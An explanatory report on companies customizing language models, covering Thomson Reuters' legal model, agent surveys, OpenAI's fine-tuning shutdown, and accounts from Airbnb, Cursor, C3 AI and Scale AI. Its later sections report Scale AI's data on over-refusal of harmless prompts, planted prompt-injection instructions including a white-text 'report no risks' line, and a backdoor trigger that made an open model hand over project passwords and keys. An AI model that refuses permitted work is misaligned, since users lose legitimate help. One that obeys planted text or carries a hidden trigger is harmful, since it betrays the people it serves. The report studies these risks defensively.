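Combining answers in this way brought the base model's average across four groups of tests to 71.2, close to the 71.9 that Thomson scored with single answers. Training still makes sense for a heavily used product, because the combined answers cost about four times as much to produce.

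Kardos-Nyheim considers the instruction-following score the clearest evidence that specialising the model did not narrow it. That score combines IFEval, which a program marks, with FollowBench, which a judge model marks. On IFEval, Thomson scored 89.9, down from 91.4 for the base model. If the two tests count equally, the FollowBench score must have risen from about 80 to 93. The fall on IFEval is small enough to be noise, so the model probably kept its ability to follow instructions. The evidence that it improved substantially comes only from FollowBench, and is only as reliable as the judge model's marking.

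### What caused the losses

Most of the losses came from value realignment, even though it used far less computing power than any other stage. Snowdon scored lower than the base model on five of the eight tests in the table, sometimes much lower.

The robustness score combines two legal tests. In the first, the model must identify which facts are missing from a question. Scores on this test changed little, from 52.7 for the base model to 51.1 for Snowdon and 57.9 for Thomson. In the second, a user asks for a passage that relies on a case a court has since overruled, and the model should decline or explain the problem. If both tests count equally, scores on the second fell from about 81 for the base model to 33 for Snowdon, then recovered to only 63 for Thomson. Thomson would therefore mishandle such requests about twice as often as its base model, which is a serious weakness in a product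 for lawyers.

More than four-fifths of Snowdon's additional failures in adversarial testing involved unreliable information or harmful content. The realignment data excluded machine-written refusals and evasions and favoured answers that engaged with the question. This may have contributed to these failures by making the model more willing to go along with requests in general. Steering against needless refusals had a similar effect in Goyal and Daumé's experiments.

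The team had missed this in an earlier check, where refusals fell by only 0.8 points, probably because the adversarial test covers far more than plainly unsafe requests. The earlier check was run with reasoning switched off, but that doesn't explain the difference, since the adversarial score also fell by almost 15 points with reasoning off. The contract company could make the same mistake if it tested its model only on obvious requests for help with fraud.

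Realignment did much less damage to the small model. Its score on legal agent tasks rose from 69.5 to 71.5, while robustness fell from 48.7 to 47.3 and the adversarial score from 89.2 to 87.7. The losses in the large model may therefore have been avoidable. But the small Snowdon is version 1.1 and the large one is version 1.0, so the team may have improved the procedure in between.

The coding loss is less certain. Scores for fixing real software barely changed, and most of the drop came from Terminal-Bench, where the score fell from 54.0 to 47.7 in Snowdon and 48.3 in Thomson. That test has only 89 tasks, so the final loss is about five tasks. However, the small model also lost almost 7 points on Terminal-Bench during realignment and recovered only about 2, so chance is a less likely explanation. The first round of DPO also lowered the coding score on CapTrack by about 3%.

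The reason the other scores recovered is less clear, because the main table has no results for the stages between Snowdon and Thomson. The first round of DPO raised the CapTrack safety score by 4.5%, and RL then rewarded safe answers and good behaviour under adverse instructions. Training with search tools probably helped with the legal agent tasks. In the company's legal research test, the score for claims supported by their citations also fell and then mostly recovered, from 0.85 for the base model to 0.71 for Snowdon and 0.83 for Thomson.

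### Blind comparisons by legal experts

Benchmarks can't measure whether lawyers would want to use the answers, so the team asked 35 of the roughly 1,500 attorney-editors who write Thomson Reuters' legal content to compare Thomson with five commercial models. The raters wrote 3,035 requests based on their daily work, about two-thirds of them legal. For each request, they saw two answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote which.

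The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred Thomson, followed by the percentage in which they preferred the other model. The rest were ties.

| Other model | Legal requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 / 33 | 47 / 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64 / 28 | 43 / 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63 / 29 | 59 / 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 / 26 | 46 / 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 / 30 | 50 / 31 |

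Thomson's legal answers were no more likely to be right than the other models' answers. On a 100-point scale for legal soundness, Thomson scored from 1.2 points below the other models to 2.4 above. It scored 5 to 10 points higher on completeness and 6 to 9 points higher on usefulness.

Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models could search the web. Chen, Parker and colleagues therefore describe the study as a comparison of complete systems rather than of models. They also compared the full Thomson system with reduced versions. On legal requests, raters preferred the full system to one with only news search by 57% to 24%, which suggests the legal databases helped a lot.

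But on legal requests, the full system did no better than the model alone (41% preferred the full system and 40% the model). If the databases were responsible for Thomson's popularity, removing all the tools should have reduced it at least as much as removing some. Perhaps news search led the model to focus less on the law. The full system also had more detailed instructions, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the tools.

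### The Westlaw objection

Before the technical report came out, the company published a test with 53 legal research questions. Thomson searched Westlaw and Practical Law, the company's library of legal guidance, while its two competitors searched the open web. According to Kardos-Nyheim, Thomson scored 0.83 for claims supported by their citations, and the competitors scored 0.65 and 0.68. Their scores for completeness were close to Thomson's.

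Bob Ambrogi, who writes the legal technology blog LawSites, objected that the comparison tested the sources the models searched more than the models themselves. He argued that any good model with access to Westlaw should beat one searching the web, and that the company had not shown how the competitors would perform with the same access.

Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, replied that it had also run that test, using a simpler research system than the one in the product. Four models with access to the company's content received overall scores from 0.81 to 0.91. Thomson's score of 0.89 was competitive but not the highest.

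The technical report strengthens Ambrogi's case. When every model used the same research system and databases, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.8 on legal research overall, Thomson 88.9 and the uncustomized Qwen3.5-397B 87.3. On whether citations supported the claims, Qwen scored 0.85, slightly higher than Thomson's 0.83. Thomson's large lead over models searching the web therefore seems to have come from the databases, not the training. Training did make the reports more complete, raising the completeness score from 0.82 to 0.87.

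Ambrogi also noticed that the company had tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had it on. Hron said the reasoning results weren't ready in time, and that he expected them to be better but not dramatically better. The chart of average scores in the technical report still shows GPT-5.5 without reasoning.

### Use in the product

Thomson went into commercial use in August 2026 as the default model for Tabular Analysis in CoCounsel Legal, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant for lawyers. Tabular Analysis reviews many documents and puts the answers in a table. LawSites reports that the company started with this feature because structured review has a clear standard of accuracy, and that it plans to extend Thomson to its other legal and tax products over the following year.

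The company's published accounts don't include the share of CoCounsel's work that Thomson handles. The company's in-house computing platform has handled 146 million requests since April, but that figure can't be used to estimate Thomson's share because the platform also runs other models and serves internal research.

### The limits of one company's report

Thomson is good evidence that a company can train a very large, finished model on its own field while keeping most of the model's other abilities. The laboratory experiments couldn't establish that because their models were too small. Snowdon's overall average was slightly higher than the base model's, but it did much worse on a few tests, and its scores help trace those losses to realignment.

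The evidence is weaker on why the method worked. The team combined many techniques and produced one final model at each size, so nobody can tell which safeguards were essential or how much the results would vary if the team trained the models again. The search for merging ratios comes closest to a controlled experiment.

Many of the tests also resemble the training. RL rewarded complete reports with well-supported citations, and the research benchmark measures much the same qualities. The company built twenty of the benchmarks itself, which keeps their questions out of other developers' training data but makes the results hard for outsiders to reproduce. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, ran three other tests, on legal research, tax and finance, and anyone can test the small model.

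None of these results come from customers' documents, so they can't show how often Tabular Analysis misses a clause in a bad scan, or whether lawyers catch the mistake. Readers could find out only if Thomson Reuters published error rates from the product itself, preferably alongside those of the model it replaced.

The contract company can't spend $40 million, but it can copy the comparison that mattered most. Before paying for any training, it should give the base model the same documents, search tools and instructions that the customized model would have. In legal research, giving Qwen these resources brought it within two points of Thomson.

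## Surveys, shorter company reports and suppliers' records

Few companies could copy what Thomson Reuters did, and many that build on language models don't train them at all. Some of the best figures on this come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents, which are systems that use a language model and software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 development teams and collected 306 valid responses to an online survey. Of those responses, 86 were about systems in production or on trial with real users.

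### Training or prompting

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 used models without SFT or RL of their own. Five used SFT, and one used models trained with RL for scientific discovery. Three of the five SFT teams trained models only for some large clients, where they had the data and could justify the cost. Four of the five used untuned models alongside the tuned ones.

Thomson Reuters works in a similar way. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) cites its chief technology officer as saying that the company's Thomson model handles about 5% to 10% of the model use inside CoCounsel, and that commercial models and smaller ones handle the rest.

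The summary of Pan and colleagues' paper says that 70% of agents rely on prompting instead of training. This figure comes from 14 of 20 interviews, though it appears alongside percentages from the survey. The 20 teams weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

The teams objected to training mainly because SFT and RL take a lot of work, and a team has to repeat much of it when the supplier replaces the underlying model. Two teams said that existing models met their needs. Speed was a reason to train, and three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had tuned a model.

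Prompting still requires some upkeep. Some teams found that a newer model broke prompts and workflows they had built around the old one, so they kept both models running. Among 53 deployed systems in the survey, 34% had system prompts written by hand, 45% had prompts drafted by hand with a language model's help, and 9% used an optimiser, a program that searches for wording that scores better. About half of the prompts had fewer than 500 tokens, but some had more than 10,000.

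### How teams test

Only 31 of the 86 responses covered testing methods. Of these, 74% reported having people check the outputs, 52% reported using another model as a judge and 42% reported using fixed rules (respondents could choose several methods). All the interviewed teams that used a judge model also had people review its work.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a system and compare the results. An A/B test can catch damage to common tasks, but its coverage depends on what users happen to ask during the test. The contract company might not learn that its model had become worse at German leases until a client sent one.

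*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a newer interview study, found similar habits. Twelve participants began with informal "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and judged whether the answers seemed right. Thirteen had used automatic tests on complete systems, but practitioners often found the standard metrics close to useless. The study covered testing rather than how teams customize models, so it can't show whether training has become more common since 2025.

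Cost is one reason not to run a full benchmark after every change. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A full test took about 520 questions. Using 200 questions, each chosen based on the earlier answers, gave an estimate of the full score with an average error of 1.03 percentage points. She and Lin deployed a simpler method, with fixed sets of questions balanced by difficulty. The contract company could do the same for routine checks, but it would need the full set before a release, because an accurate overall score can still hide a collapse in one ability.

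Pan and colleagues' sample leaves out many teams and systems. They found their first interviewees through professional contacts, most teams were in the Americas, and some companies' policies didn't allow them to take part. They advertised the survey largely through events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and through social networks. Their main results cover only systems that had reached users, so a team that trained a model, found that the training had damaged something important and gave up would not appear in them. The main results also leave out customized models that aren't agents, such as simple classifiers. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

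### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

The teams that worried about upkeep had good reason to, because OpenAI is closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models themselves and will soon retire many of the models they tuned.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days lose access to training |
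| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI's evaluation tools shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start new training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down |

A tuned model works only until its base model shuts down. If a customer tuned GPT-4.1 on 5 January, the last possible day, the tuned model would work for nine days. OpenAI announced GPT-4.1's retirement on 14 October, three months before the shutdown, although its general policy is to give at least six months' notice for widely available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less.

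In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted. Another expected six months' notice before the model became unavailable.

If the contract company had tuned GPT-4.1, it would still have its 1,800 training examples, but not the trained weights, which stay with OpenAI. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. The company could write a prompt for that model or train an open one, and might find that a newer model needs no training. Whatever it chose, it would have to repeat its tests of bad scans, unusual requests and refusals, because results for GPT-4.1 are weak evidence of how a different model would perform.

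It should also run its full test set on the old model before 14 January and save the answers. Without them, it would probably have no way to find out after that date whether the replacement was worse. OpenAI similarly advises sending representative requests to both models and comparing the outputs, speed and cost before switching. Some customers may be able to pay for continued access, but they have to arrange this with the sales team.

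Researchers will also lose access to models they have studied. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Dubiński and colleagues found hidden triggers in tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Dierking and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to study steerability. Once these models shut down, outside researchers won't be able to repeat the experiments on them or try new triggers on the old tuned versions. They can still use open models, several of which show the same effects, but this service was one of the few ways for outsiders to study what fine-tuning does to a leading company's models.

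Other suppliers still sell customization, mostly of open models. *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, November 2026) announced wider access through Microsoft Foundry to Nvidia's open models and tools for customizing them. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) advertises a service that trains open models for businesses and government agencies. According to Lorica, Reddit used Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies partly trained models and the systems to train them further.

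A company that downloads an open model can keep running it for as long as it likes, but it also takes on more of the risk. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, warns that companies that run open models themselves may have no supplier to compensate them for harmful or inaccurate outputs. It recommends human review and technical checks.

### Airbnb's policy classifier

Airbnb, Cursor, C3 AI and Scale AI have described models they customized. They report much less testing than Thomson Reuters does, so the main things to look for in their accounts are what each company tuned, what it measured and whether it tested anything outside the task.

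Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a model that screens content on Airbnb for violations of its policy on pricing and payments. They fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, a small open model, on hundreds of thousands of examples and tested it on 10,000 others. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really break the policy) and recall (the share of violations the model flags):

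F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. With the same short prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of 0.88. A much longer prompt, with worked examples of violations and common mistakes, raised the leading commercial models' scores by one to three points, enough to roughly match the tuned model.

The small tuned model's main advantages were speed and cost. Airbnb needs an answer within 200 milliseconds. The tuned model typically took 35, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900. At thousands of requests a minute, those commercial models would cost about a hundred times as much. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, they would be cheaper than renting a chip for the tuned model. The contract company would probably never reach that volume, so on cost alone it would do better with a commercial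 model.

The comparison slightly favours the tuned model, because it gives each item a score and Gibson and Elmalaha reported its F1 at whichever score cut-off worked best on the test data. Most of the commercial models answered only yes or no, so they had no cut-off to adjust. With 10,000 examples this probably made little difference, and ranking the models by accuracy gave nearly the same order.

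The benchmark covers only this one task. It is reasonable not to test for forgetting, because the classifier won't be used for other tasks. Robustness and steerability matter more. Users who want to get around the policy can reword what they write. If Airbnb changed the policy and updated the prompt, the model might keep enforcing the old rules, much as Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models kept using the old commands. Gibson and Elmalaha do say that a leading model with a good prompt is often better for tasks that change every week.

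### Cursor's coding model

The team behind Cursor, a coding tool that its own website now calls Grok Build, customized a far larger model, Kimi K2.5, which is open and has about a trillion parameters. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), the team continued the model's pre-training mostly on code, added a short period of SFT, and then used RL on many coding tasks. The RL tasks ran in a close copy of the Cursor product, with the same tools.

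The team give two scores for the base model on the public benchmarks, one that they measured using Cursor's own software and one that the model's developer reported.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, developer's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bugs in several programming languages, is either 8.6 or 0.7 points, depending on which base score is used. Composer 2 was trained with Cursor's tools and Kimi K2.5 was not, so some of the larger gain may come from that familiarity. The gain on Terminal-Bench is at least 10.9 points with either base score, which is better evidence of new skill.

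The largest gain was on CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. It had good reason to do so, since the typical task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and has much shorter, vaguer instructions. But outsiders can't check the tasks, and the company trained the model on work chosen to resemble them.

RL also had side effects, as the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. The team noticed this during training and added rewards to discourage these habits. They also found that RL improved both the average result and the best of several attempts. The improvement in the best attempt suggests that RL did more than make the model repeat solutions it could already find.

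Cursor also tests whether the model follows instructions, handles ambiguous requests and leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question. These are good tests of steerability, but the report gives no scores for them. It also gives no results outside coding. That may not matter much to programmers, though they also ask a coding assistant to explain things and write plans.

The next version, Composer 2.5, followed the same recipe. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents. This is good evidence that the finished product codes well, but it doesn't show how much the customization contributed, because the ranking compares products with each other rather than the customized model with its base model.

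### C3 AI's coding model

C3 AI had a stronger reason to train a model, because its software uses a private system of data types that hardly appears in public training data. Lorica reports that general models able to look up C3's documents passed only 11% of the company's own coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised this to about 60%, but each answer took around two minutes. C3 then trained a model called Narwhal, which writes C3 code and helps with documentation and customer support. The company has repeated the process through five generations of open models.

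The 11% and 60% are scores for models that C3 had not trained. They show why C3 wanted to train a model, but not whether the training worked. As with Thomson, a fair comparison would give Narwhal and its base model the same documents and tools.

### Scale AI's safety training

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports the opposite kind of customization, which was meant to make Nvidia's Nemotron models safer and so risked making them less useful.

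The team first trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with SFT and DPO to resist requests for help with weapons and attacks. Their benchmark, FORTRESS, pairs 500 dangerous prompts with 500 harmless ones that look similar. With reasoning switched on, the risk score (lower is better) fell from 25.8 to 15.3, but the score for refusing harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. SFT alone had lowered the risk score to 20.8 without increasing refusals of harmless prompts, so the increase came from the later stages. A company whose users often ask about chemicals or explosives for legitimate reasons might prefer to stop after SFT.

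The team then used RL to teach a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to sort people by traits such as a guessed religion or national origin. After training, it declined 59% of 260 such requests, up from 8%. It still completed 99.8% of matching requests that left out the profiling. Training took 27 chip-hours and cost about $186.

This time the team also tested generalisation. The training data did not cover tenant screening or law enforcement, but the model declined 54% of profiling requests in those areas. If the base model also declined about 8% of these requests, most of the new behaviour carried over. Scores for instruction following stayed within the margin of error, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests on one test and left slightly more questions unanswered on another. It still did not decline about 107 of the 260 profiling requests.

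A third experiment tested a problem similar to the hidden text that worries the contract company. After training, Bolt ignored 93% of planted instructions designed to make it waste tokens, up from 47%. This improvement may not carry over to a line in white type that tells the model to report no risks.

Scale AI tested harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, as well as areas outside the training data, which the other company reports mostly leave out. But it also built FORTRESS and the profiling test, wrote much of the training data, and sells this kind of training. The results would be more convincing if somebody else had written the dangerous prompts.

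### Guidance on open-weight models

Scale AI chose its targets from guidance that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October 2026. Scovetta (2026) introduced the guidance for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the guidance sorts 30 types of risk into five groups: cybersecurity, data protection, content, the way people interact with AI, and bias.

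The guidance warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while its performance on the task stays the same. Qi and colleagues' results from 2023 are consistent with this.

Under the guidance, a company should confirm where its model came from before running any of these tests. The developer can attach a cryptographic signature, which lets the company check that its copy is identical to the published one. If there is no signature, the company should record this as an unresolved risk. Tests of behaviour can't replace the check, because a model may misbehave only when its input contains a trigger that nobody has thought to test. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid such a trigger in a small open model. When the trigger appeared while the model was running in a coding tool, the model handed over the project's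 passwords and keys.

Nvidia has since released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests to go with the guidance. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report, companies can use the tests to assess a model, train the model to reduce the risks they find, and then assess it again. A company should also repeat the assessment after training the model for its own business, even if nothing in its data seems dangerous.

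### Missing failures

Companies have little reason to report a customization that failed. If half of all projects succeeded, and companies reported half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures, ten out of every eleven reports would describe a success. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the contract company can't estimate its chances from four favourable company reports.

Accounts of successes sometimes mention earlier failures. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters first tried simpler fine-tuning with LoRA, which improved the models on the target tasks but made them worse at others. If the company had stopped there, outsiders might never have heard about the failure.

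The companies also choose what to measure. Airbnb and Cursor sell products that depend on their models, and Scale AI sells the training itself. These interests don't make their scores false, but the most believable results are those that count against the company, such as the rise in needless refusals that Scale AI reported. Missing results are hard to interpret. For example, readers can't tell from Cursor's report whether its model became better or worse at following instructions.

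Surveys can include companies that would never publish a technical report, but they depend on what developers know and are willing to say. For example, a developer who has never compared a customized model with its base can't report whether it has forgotten anything. Pan and colleagues say they are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could find failures that developers have missed.
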